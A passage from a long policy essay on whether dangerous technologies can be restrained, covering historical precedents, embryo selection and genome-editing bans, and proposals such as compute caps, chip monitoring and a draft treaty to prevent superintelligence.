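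Maas argued that people underestimate how often governments leave technologies undeveloped, because weapons that were never built get much less attention than weapons that were used. Historians who find an abandoned project may also assume it would never have worked. But he acknowledged that many of his cases had little to do with caution. Some governments gave up because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and some technologies arrived late only because nobody had thought of them sooner.

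A few cases are also weaker than they first appear. Maas mentioned a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but many historians now describe it as strict licensing, under which villagers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. Maas concluded only that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint. He thought restraint would be harder for AI than for most of his examples, which tended to have a long and uncertain path to any payoff, a single institution in charge, or strong public aversion.

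### Has anyone ever stopped something so useful?

During the 2023 debate, a reader commenting on *Comments on Manheim's “What's in a Pause?”* raised the most serious objection to all these examples. The reader thought nobody in the last 150 years had successfully paused a technology even 1% as useful as a nuclear weapon. Chemicals that damage the ozone layer had replacements, and nuclear power has cheaper rivals. Genetic engineering of people takes too long to produce results. Nerve gas is a poor substitute for a nuclear bomb, and germs may infect the side that releases them. On this view, governments gave up little by restricting these technologies.

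Nuclear weapons don't fit this objection well. Maas counted between 31 and 38 countries that had nuclear weapons programmes. Governments abandoned most of these programmes, some of which never got beyond discussion, which shows that states sometimes turn down great military power. But many of these states had a nuclear-armed ally, which partly substituted for having their own weapons, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so this is not a precedent for a worldwide ban.

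Another participant answered with vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. An ordinary trial has to wait to see which of its thousands of volunteers catch the disease naturally. In 2020, about 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in challenge trials for Covid-19. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes three major efforts to organise them. However, regulators had approved several vaccines before the first such trial began.

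AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates the harm from not running challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines. If researchers had finished their preparations by July 2020, a challenge trial could have taken two months instead of the four that the ordinary trials took. The paper spreads the pandemic's total harm to the United States evenly over 25 months, which puts the American loss from a two-month delay at $0.8 to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. It multiplies the dollar figure by four to estimate the worldwide loss. These figures are very uncertain. A second method, which compares deaths in the year before vaccines were widely available with deaths in the year after, gives only 20,000 American lives. Both methods assume that factories could have supplied the vaccine two months sooner.

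Even if the true figure is several times lower, this was an extremely valuable technology. Ethics committees could hold it back because they face a scandal if they approve a fatal experiment, but hear no complaint from the people a blocked experiment might have saved. Drug companies wanted faster trials, but they couldn't overrule the committees or the regulators. Some governments did break with normal practice in 2020. Russia approved a vaccine before large trials had started, but it didn't run a challenge trial first.

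The participant who gave this example added that the trials were worth more than the three biggest AI laboratories combined. That was in 2023, and investors now value the laboratories far more highly, so the two values are much closer.

The sceptical reader accepted that the vaccines were valuable but replied that a vaccine company can't charge for all the lives it saves, whereas an AI company can sell $20 worth of labour for $1 and keep the dollar. Running challenge trials gives a country a slightly older population, while powerful AI might let it overthrow its rivals' governments. AI Impacts also says that the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who would have gained from the technologies.

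This reply seems right to me, and it narrows the original objection. People have held back technologies of enormous value to society, but there is no clear case of them holding back, worldwide and for decades, a technology that would have brought enormous wealth or power to anyone who developed it anyway. Challenge trials were also delayed more than banned, since researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018.

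### How much a handful of cases can prove

The six cases in the table are too few to separate the effects of seven factors. Even if each factor were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. Several factors also occur together. Human cloning, for example, has a small payoff, good substitutes and strong moral aversion, so nobody can tell which of these has prevented it, or whether aversion would be enough if cloning were profitable.

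Grace and AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted, so their cases can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds. Estimating the success rate would require a list of all serious attempts to stop a technology, including the forgotten failures. Maas is right that unbuilt technologies are easy to overlook, but so are secret violations, and nobody knows which omission causes the larger error.

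The cases are still enough to refute the claim that restraint never works when large sums are at stake. They also give some reason to expect a ban to struggle if whoever breaks it benefits quickly, because that pattern has a plausible mechanism and doesn't depend on counting examples. They are very little evidence on whether a ban can last a century. The oldest international ban in the table, the biological weapons treaty, took effect in 1975, and for most of its first two decades a huge illegal programme was running without most of the world knowing.

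## Is genetic enhancement a second such technology, and can it be banned?

Genetic enhancement covers methods that differ greatly in power and legal status, though Alexander wrote about it in *Pause For Thought* as if it were one technology. Embryo selection means choosing among IVF embryos by scores that add up many small genetic effects, and American companies sell it openly. Heritable genome editing means altering the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to descendants. The first scientist to announce that he had done this went to prison. To flip the gameboard, a method would have to make enough people much more intelligent before the dangers on Alexander's list reach a crisis.

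### How embryo selection works

A woman takes hormones that ripen several eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs, and a laboratory fertilises them and grows the embryos for several days. Technicians remove a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score. The score counts the genetic variants that studies have linked to a trait and gives more weight to those with stronger links. The clinic transfers the embryo with the best score and freezes the others.

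The embryos are siblings, so their scores vary only about half as much as those of unrelated people. If a score explains a share R² of the differences in IQ between people, the expected gain from picking the best of n embryos is

15 × √(R²/2) × m

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and m is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average. This last number grows slowly. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, explains why in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. After ten embryos, the next one has about a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far. After a thousand, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the improvement is usually tiny.

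Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes their simulation of ten million couples, in which the siblings' IQs had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. To select across that whole spread, a clinic would need a score that explained half the variation in IQ, and no such score existed then or exists now.

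Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested a real polygenic score that explained 4.3% of the differences in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random to make 500 imaginary couples and simulated children for each. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten added about 3 IQ points. Choosing the highest-scoring of five, the usual number of embryos from one IVF cycle, added about 2.5.

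The table applies the formula to three levels of accuracy. It gives slightly larger gains than the simulation did.

| Embryos | m | IQ gain if the score explains 50% | If it explains 14% | If it explains 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.1 |

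The 2014 and 2019 estimates differ because they assume different accuracies for the score, and hardly at all because of their methods. Selecting from a thousand embryos gives only about twice the gain of selecting from ten. Karavani and colleagues put the ratio at 1.7, using a rougher formula in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos.

These gains are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. Suppose a score explained 15% of the differences in IQ, and average parents chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. Karavani and colleagues calculated that the child would have an expected IQ of 106, but that the actual IQ could easily be anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one-in-four chance of being below 100. They also looked at height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers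 on our paper*, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

### What sellers and sceptics now claim

Companies quote larger gains than the 2019 estimate, partly because newer scores draw on more data. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by advocates of enhancement, says that a test from the company Heliospect could raise a child's IQ by 3 to 7 points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. A reader's comment at Aporia, an online magazine, reports that the online calculator of another company, Herasight, gives a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos. That gain requires a score that explains about 18% of the differences in IQ, by the formula above, and assumes that the best embryo implants.

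*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an independent analysis by the geneticist Sasha Gusev in The Infinitesimal, gives a more cautious estimate, with an upper bound of about 6 IQ points from ten embryos. It is based on a score that explains 14% of the differences between siblings. Gusev points out that a person's results on two IQ tests typically differ by about 8 points. Parents might therefore never notice the gain, but the comparison matters less for a society, because test errors average out across thousands of children while a real gain does not. The sellers and Gusev are only about a point apart on the size of the gain, and mostly disagree about whether it is worth having.

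Nobody has yet measured the gain in children born from selected embryos. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, describes polygenic screening as experimental and says most of the data come from models. Scores for disease have similar problems. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* tested breast cancer scores on families and on embryos from couples already screening for serious inherited conditions. The embryo chosen by score usually differed from the one chosen by appearance by only 10 to 12 points in the score ranking, and the study advised against using such scores on their own.

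Much of the theoretical gain is also lost during IVF. The best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant, or may be miscarried, and the parents then use the second best. When Branwen modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients and the best score available in 2016, the gain fell from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. Carmi Lab adds that scores predict worse within families than between strangers, and considerably worse for people without European ancestry. Parents who also select for height and health will gain less on each trait.

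Even if none of these losses occurred, selection would change society very little at the current scale of IVF. About one in forty American babies is conceived through IVF. If all their parents chose the best of five embryos using a score that explained 14% of the differences in IQ, those children would gain 4.6 IQ points on average, and the average for their whole generation would rise by about 0.1. The number of people in that generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 4%. That might be worth having, but it wouldn't overturn forecasts for the next century. Shulman and Bostrom also thought selection alone was unlikely to have drastic effects within fifty years.

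### Editing, and eggs grown from stem cells

Editing could in principle do much more than selection, because its effect depends on how many variants researchers change and doesn't level off as the gains from selection do. The usual tool is CRISPR, which uses an enzyme to cut DNA at a place researchers choose. But intelligence involves thousands of variants. An unusually strong one adds about 0.3 IQ points per copy, so a gain of 15 points would take about fifty edits even if every variant were that strong.

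Researchers also don't know which variants to edit. A polygenic score can work with markers that sit close to the variants that matter, because relatives usually inherit the two together, but editing a marker wouldn't change the trait. Each edit also risks damaging the embryo. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University found that cutting a gene in human embryos often made them lose part or all of the chromosome that carries it. Newer tools change single letters without cutting both strands of the DNA, but nobody has safely made dozens of changes in a human embryo.

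Eggs grown from stem cells would help selection instead. Researchers would turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, hundreds at a time. According to the table, selecting from a thousand embryos with a score that explained 14% of the differences would gain about 13 points. The eggs would also make iterated embryo selection possible. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes Shulman and Bostrom's four steps: choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each generation would take six months or less, and nobody would have to be born in between. Shulman and Bostrom estimated gains of up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten.

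Gains that large would flip the gameboard if they were real. A few thousand people far more intelligent than anyone now alive could transform research on vaccines, energy and perhaps government. But the estimate assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up in the same way far outside the range of people studied, and an IQ of 200 has no clear meaning on existing tests. The children would also be less closely related to their intended parents, and laboratories would have to start with many donors to avoid inbreeding.

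The eggs are the main obstacle. Japanese researchers produced live mice from stem-cell eggs in 2012, but human eggs have proved much harder to make. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites an undated forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, with a median of 2033, for the first human birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon moved the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and fertilised them. About 9% grew to the stage at which a clinic might transfer an embryo, but these had abnormal chromosomes. This method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it could not supply hundreds of eggs even if it worked perfectly.

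### Waiting for the children to grow up

A child conceived in 2027 would probably finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. If iterated selection or large-scale editing needs another ten years of development, the first strongly enhanced scientists would start work in the 2060s. Superintelligence could start work as soon as somebody built it.

On Alexander's older estimate, waiting thirty years for enhancement carries a 19% risk of ruin, nearly as high as the risk he assigns to AI, though not all of that ruin would be permanent. Relying on enhancement instead of AI is therefore risky even if the method itself is perfectly safe. On the forecasting tournament's much lower estimates, the wait would be far less dangerous.

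Some advocates hope to avoid the delay by editing genes in adults' brains. That would require getting an editing tool into a large share of the brain's cells, and many of the variants linked to intelligence may have most of their effect before birth or in childhood. Nobody has shown that editing can make an adult more intelligent.

The wait also makes enhancement a poor response to AI if nobody pauses AI. If Alexander's forecasts are right, AI will probably be able to do most knowledge work before a child conceived in 2027 turns eighteen. Enhancement therefore matters most if there is a long halt to AI, which is the scenario his argument is about.

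### Enhancement as a way around AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combine the two policies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. They suggest that humanity could use the time to make some people more intelligent. They think the first attempt to align a superintelligence has to succeed, because there may be no survivors to try again. They also think today's researchers are not good enough at telling a sound plan from one that only looks sound, but that enhanced researchers might be.

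They see enhancement as a route to safe AI rather than a permanent substitute for it. Someone who never wants to build superintelligence could still hope that more intelligent people would reduce the other dangers. Either way, the plan requires enhancement to stay legal while AI is banned. The plan would fail at the start if both were banned, as Alexander feared.

MIRI was once unsure whether enhancement would help. Its *New Paper* (2013), which announced work by Shulman and Bostrom, suggested that iterated selection might be one of very few ways to raise human intelligence enough to affect whether AI goes well. A more intelligent humanity might be wiser, but the extra talent might also speed up work on making AI powerful more than work on making it safe, because safety work is harder to divide among many people. A firm ban on AI would reduce this risk but not remove it, since brilliant programmers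 might find ways to train powerful systems with very little compute.

The same doubt applies to pandemics. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, thought extreme enhancement could produce people able to solve existential risks, provided humanity lasted until they grew up. Another replied that smarter people can have more dangerous ideas. If the yearly risk of a deliberate pandemic rises with the number of people able to cause one, enhancement would raise that risk unless enhanced people were less likely to misuse their ability or were better at building defences. Neither is certain, and intelligence scores don't measure motives.

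Safety is the most immediate objection. Selection only picks among embryos the parents could have had anyway, so its risks are fairly small, but not zero. Carmi Lab notes that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism. IVF is expensive and uncomfortable, and carries some health risks for the mother. Editing can create new defects, which the child could pass on to their own children.

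Consent is a separate problem, because a child cannot agree to an experimental edit or undo it later. Defenders reply that no child agrees to its genes or its upbringing, which is true but doesn't justify adding an unusual risk. The case for taking that risk is much stronger when an edit prevents a fatal disease than when it might add a fraction of an IQ point.

Enhancement could also widen inequality. If only current IVF patients used large-scale selection for intelligence, Branwen expected their children to dominate the next generation's elite positions. Public funding could reduce the problem, as it does for ordinary IVF in some countries. But a government that pays for selection might also start deciding which traits are desirable, recalling the history of forced sterilisation. Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* links selection to eugenics in its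 title. Parents who choose for themselves are not coerced, as the people whom states sterilised were, though clinics, insurers and relatives could still pressure them.

### The ban on editing

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the girls had little to gain. The edits did not match the natural variant that protects some people, and some of the girls' cells appeared to have different edits from others. A third edited child was born the following year.

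Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting gene-edited embryos, but they did not stop He Jiankui, and outsiders learned of the births of edited babies only as he was preparing to publicise them. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who said in 2019 that he wanted to produce edited babies, did not go ahead.

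Legal opposition is unusually broad. Françoise Baylis and three colleagues surveyed 106 countries for *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. No country expressly permitted it. Some of the policies were only guidelines, however, which may carry no criminal penalty.

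A sentence in the United States budget effectively bans trials that would involve heritable changes to embryos. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to consider applications for these trials. Nobody can lawfully run one unless the agency considers the application. Congress has to keep renewing the ban, which would end if one year's budget left it out, though the agency could still reject every application.

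In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members develop treatments that change a patient's DNA without affecting descendants, so a scandal over edited babies could damage their work. AI companies have no comparable reason to oppose more powerful AI, since they sell it.

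Investors have nevertheless begun to fund embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent disease. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries with exceptions in Baylis's survey. Manhattan Genomics also wants to correct disease-causing mutations, while Bootstrap Bio has talked about eventually offering enhancement.

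Alexander's claim looks right for editing. A company would wait decades for proof that its product raised intelligence, and the public strongly dislikes the idea. A ban can also achieve its purpose here with quite poor enforcement, since three edited children did not change civilisation and three hundred would not either. An AI ban might fail completely after a single breach, but a ban on editing fails only when clinics can treat large numbers of people, and clinics operating at that scale are hard to hide.

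Medical use could still weaken the ban. If regulators approve an edit for a fatal disease, clinics will develop the skills and tools needed for enhancement, and the law will have to distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable edits. This would probably happen gradually and publicly, so governments would have time to respond.

### Selection is already on sale

American law does not prohibit parents from selecting embryos for intelligence. Companies advertise the service, and prices in 2025 ranged from a few thousand dollars to about $50,000. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use. These warnings are not binding on companies that sell directly to parents.

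Britain and Germany are stricter and allow clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions. But in December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British patients were asking their clinics for the raw genetic data from permitted tests and sending it to Herasight in the United States to have their embryos ranked. To stop this, the government would have to withhold patients' own data or police what they did with it. Couples could also travel abroad for selection. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed Americans going to Brazil if the United States banned it, and one pointed out that a country can punish its citizens for what they do abroad. The government would first have to find out, and a child's appearance wouldn't reveal that the embryo had been selected.

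Public disapproval may not last. An EA Forum post cites surveys in which between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Support for IVF was also low before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, then rose sharply. Support for selecting embryos for intelligence might not rise in the same way, because IVF gave infertile couples a child they could not otherwise have, while selection would only give parents a slightly different child.

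Embryo selection as clinics now practise it is probably harder to ban than advanced AI. Training a leading AI model takes a huge data centre, while ranking five embryos takes a genetic file and a laptop. But this doesn't rescue the world Alexander worried about, because selection among five or ten embryos is too weak to flip the gameboard. A government could fail to stop it and still block every form of genetic enhancement that would change the long-run forecast.

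Eggs made from stem cells could change this. Infertile couples have strong reasons to use them, as do same-sex couples who want children related to both partners, so many governments would probably license the technique. They would then have to stop clinics from using it for mass or iterated embryo selection. Limits on the number of embryos per patient might work, since clinics need licences and each embryo costs money to test. But a country that wanted a more intelligent population could set a higher limit, and its rivals could see the results after one generation.

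## Can AI be banned?

The data centres that train leading AI models contain thousands of specialised chips and use as much electricity as a town. Only a few companies can make the chips. Most plans to ban advanced AI rely on these facts, so their chances of success depend on how long the facts stay true.

### What a ban would forbid

A ban could cap training compute, an idea people debated in 2023. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs, and can estimate the total before training begins. But this total is only a rough guide to how dangerous the finished model will be.

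Lawmakers could instead forbid certain capabilities, such as the ability to do AI research without human help. Such a ban would more directly target what people fear. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer could therefore break the law by accident, and the dangerous model would already exist by the time a test revealed the forbidden capability.

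The most direct ban would forbid superintelligence itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because inspectors could not safely test for that ability, the paper's draft treaty, written at MIRI, forbids superintelligence and treats any unauthorised training above a compute limit as an attempt to build it.

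### Chips as a point of control

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed to make these processors, and two or three firms make most of the specialised memory the chips use. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, though they note that China is building its own supply chain.

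Large sites are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They think the size and power supply of a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s reveal its presence, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips do. With current methods, the chips in a cluster exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. If only slow cables connect the chips, the owner can keep running existing models but can't train large new ones.

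### What weakens that control

Better algorithms steadily weaken any compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched in a little over four years with 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone gave about two years' worth of gains.

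The threefold figure may overstate the progress available to small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the algorithmic gains between 2012 and 2023 came from a change that helps large models much more than small ones. If so, a cap on large training runs would stay effective for longer than the average rate implies.

A later ban could not remove open-weight models from circulation, because people already have copies. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while the leading closed models scored between 53 and 58.

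Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models, many of them open, had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Their draft would let people keep running these models but forbid anyone to retrain one with more than 10²³ operations. This limit would be hard to enforce because anyone could own up to 16 H100s without registering them, and 16 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about ten weeks.

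Chips already in circulation also make a ban harder to enforce, because monitoring new production doesn't account for them. A hidden stock big enough to train a dangerous model would be a threat even if it were a tiny share of the world's total.

The governments that would have to enforce a ban on AI have a military reason to break it. The Trump administration describes itself as racing China to develop AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" or SI. President Trump said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Two months earlier, his Secretary of War had announced a new military command for autonomous warfare.

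### Four proposals

Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in *Time* magazine in March 2023. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed "closing the gates" to superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025). Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of 2023 and published a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty the following month.

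| | Yudkowsky's shutdown | Aguirre's gate closure | MIRI's draft treaty | The 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A ceiling on training compute, with no figure, that falls over time | 10²⁷ operations to train a model, 10²⁰ a second to run it | 10²⁴ operations to train a model, 10²³ to retrain an old one | Superintelligence, with no compute limit |
| Verification | Tracking of every AI chip sold, and spying | Chips that report their use and need remote permission | Inspectors, chip registers, whistleblowers and spying | None given |
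| Penalty | Airstrikes on illegal data centres | Loss of permission to use the chips; lawsuits and, in the worst cases, prosecution | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes | None given |
| Exceptions | Perhaps AI for biology | None to the cap; lighter liability for weak, narrow or passive AI | Existing models, small runs, approved uses such as medicine | None given |

Responding to the open letter, Yudkowsky thought its proposed six-month halt was far too short, since making superintelligence safe might take thirty years or more. He wanted governments to stop new training runs and close existing large clusters, with no exemption for armies. He thought they should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre even at some risk of nuclear war. His one possible exception was for AI trained only on biology and never on text from the internet, and he would have given that up if it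 complicated the agreement.

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a ban that would interfere less with daily life. People could keep ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and medical AI could continue under supervision. Chips would have kill switches, much as nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems.

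### Aguirre's permission system

In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes starting with the United States, which hosts most of the leading companies. The president would ask companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American chips to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ operations. The government would tell other countries that it might lift this pause if they didn't follow. Within about a year, it would require companies to register all runs above 10²⁵ operations and require chipmakers to build in controls. The countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

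Under these controls, a chip in a large cluster could connect only to approved chips and would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. If a company broke the rules, the supervisor would withhold permission and the chips would stop, much as an owner can remotely lock a stolen phone. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, but Scher and colleagues think controls that could resist a determined government are two to five years away.

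Aguirre also tries to close the loophole of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model with little compute by using the output of a large one. He would count the compute used for the large model towards the small model's total.

His cap is about fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4. He acknowledges that this limit probably wouldn't prevent a general AI powerful enough to disrupt society, so he adds strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm its system causes, even if the company was careful. This would apply only to systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. He hopes companies would then build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under guaranteed human control. He argues in *Engineering the future* that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AI, but more slowly.

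Liability deters a company only from harms that leave someone able to sue it. Aguirre himself says liability isn't the right tool for preventing large-scale risks, and he wants licensing to take over once governments have set it up.

### The draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drawn on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide moratorium. Scher and colleagues' draft is much more detailed. It would have the United States and China run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only when all its members agree.

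Under the treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and use only approved training methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could allow exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

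Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every country would have to register its clusters of more than 16 H100s and keep them in monitored buildings. Owners could still use the chips to run existing models.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap useless. Governments would forbid work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI and control the design of better AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI and would be much harder to notice.

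A treaty member that broke the rules could lose its chips or face sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and all members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. A country outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise, and it might have nuclear weapons. Members could leave after a year's notice, but they would first have to give up their large clusters and chip-making equipment.

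The rule on inspecting suspected secret sites has a serious weakness because the whole Executive Council must agree to each inspection, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues adapted this part from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes against it. Without the Convention's rule, the two countries would have to rely on their own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty would offer asylum.

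### The Statement on Superintelligence

The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories include Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. The organisers' own polling, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found that 64% agreed and 5% favoured the status quo.

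The statement probably has such broad support partly because it lacks detail. People can sign it without accepting foreign inspectors in American data centres, let alone airstrikes. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many people dislike the idea of superintelligence, but weak evidence that they would accept the measures needed to prevent it.

### High caps and low caps

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft, which matters for enforcement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, if the chips use fast 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters, though these lose some speed in practice.

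| Cluster | Could other countries find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | With difficulty | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Easily | 3 hours | 4 months |

Breaking Aguirre's cap within a year would take more than 30,000 H100s, which other countries would probably notice. A government could break MIRI's cap in under two weeks with 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices and might escape detection. Aguirre's cap is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits far more powerful models.

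Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly to leave a margin for error. A model just above 10²⁴ operations would be about as large as DeepSeek-V3, which nobody considers a superintelligence, so a small violation would not be a catastrophe. The margin shrinks as algorithms improve, so their plan can't work without its restrictions on research.

Whether AI can be banned also depends on how capable existing models are. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running these models could do little to advance the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If a model can do AI research by itself, inspectors also have to check what people are using it for, which is much harder. By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading companies expected models to have this ability soon.

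### The case that nobody can stop AI

A sceptic can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still think a ban is hopeless. Suppose two rival governments both fear it. If one keeps developing it, the other gains little safety by stopping, because the rival may still build it and will be the one to control it, if anyone can. Each government therefore needs to be nearly certain that the other has stopped.

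Such certainty would be hard to get. Data centres are easy to find today partly because nobody has had a reason to hide them. A treaty would create one, and governments know how to build large underground facilities. Researchers also need little hardware to look for better algorithms, and each success reduces the number of chips a cheat would need.

Advanced AI is also harder to restrain than earlier technologies were, because it has no good substitute and whoever broke the ban could benefit quickly. On this view, a ban would mainly stop careful countries and leave AI development to reckless ones. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

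Yudkowsky and Soares reply, much as Grace did, that nobody who understood the danger would want the machine. How far this would restrain a government can be put in numbers. Suppose its rival has stopped. Let p be the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone, W the value to the government of winning, and D the loss if everyone dies. Continuing alone is better than stopping only if

(1 − p)·W > p·D

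For cheating to make sense at Alexander's 20%, winning has to be worth more than a quarter as much as avoiding extinction. At 90%, it has to be worth nine times as much, so hardly any government would cheat. But at 1%, it only has to be worth about a hundredth as much, and a government that badly wants to defeat its enemies might well accept that bet.

The argument for inevitability is therefore too strong as a general claim. If both governments believed the risk was high, each would prefer to stop as long as the other did, and verification could give them enough confidence to do so. But the argument describes well a world where leaders think the risk is small. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes a related gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which makes a much fuller case that superintelligence would be fatal than that a treaty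 is the best remedy or that governments need one now.

### Companies that paused themselves

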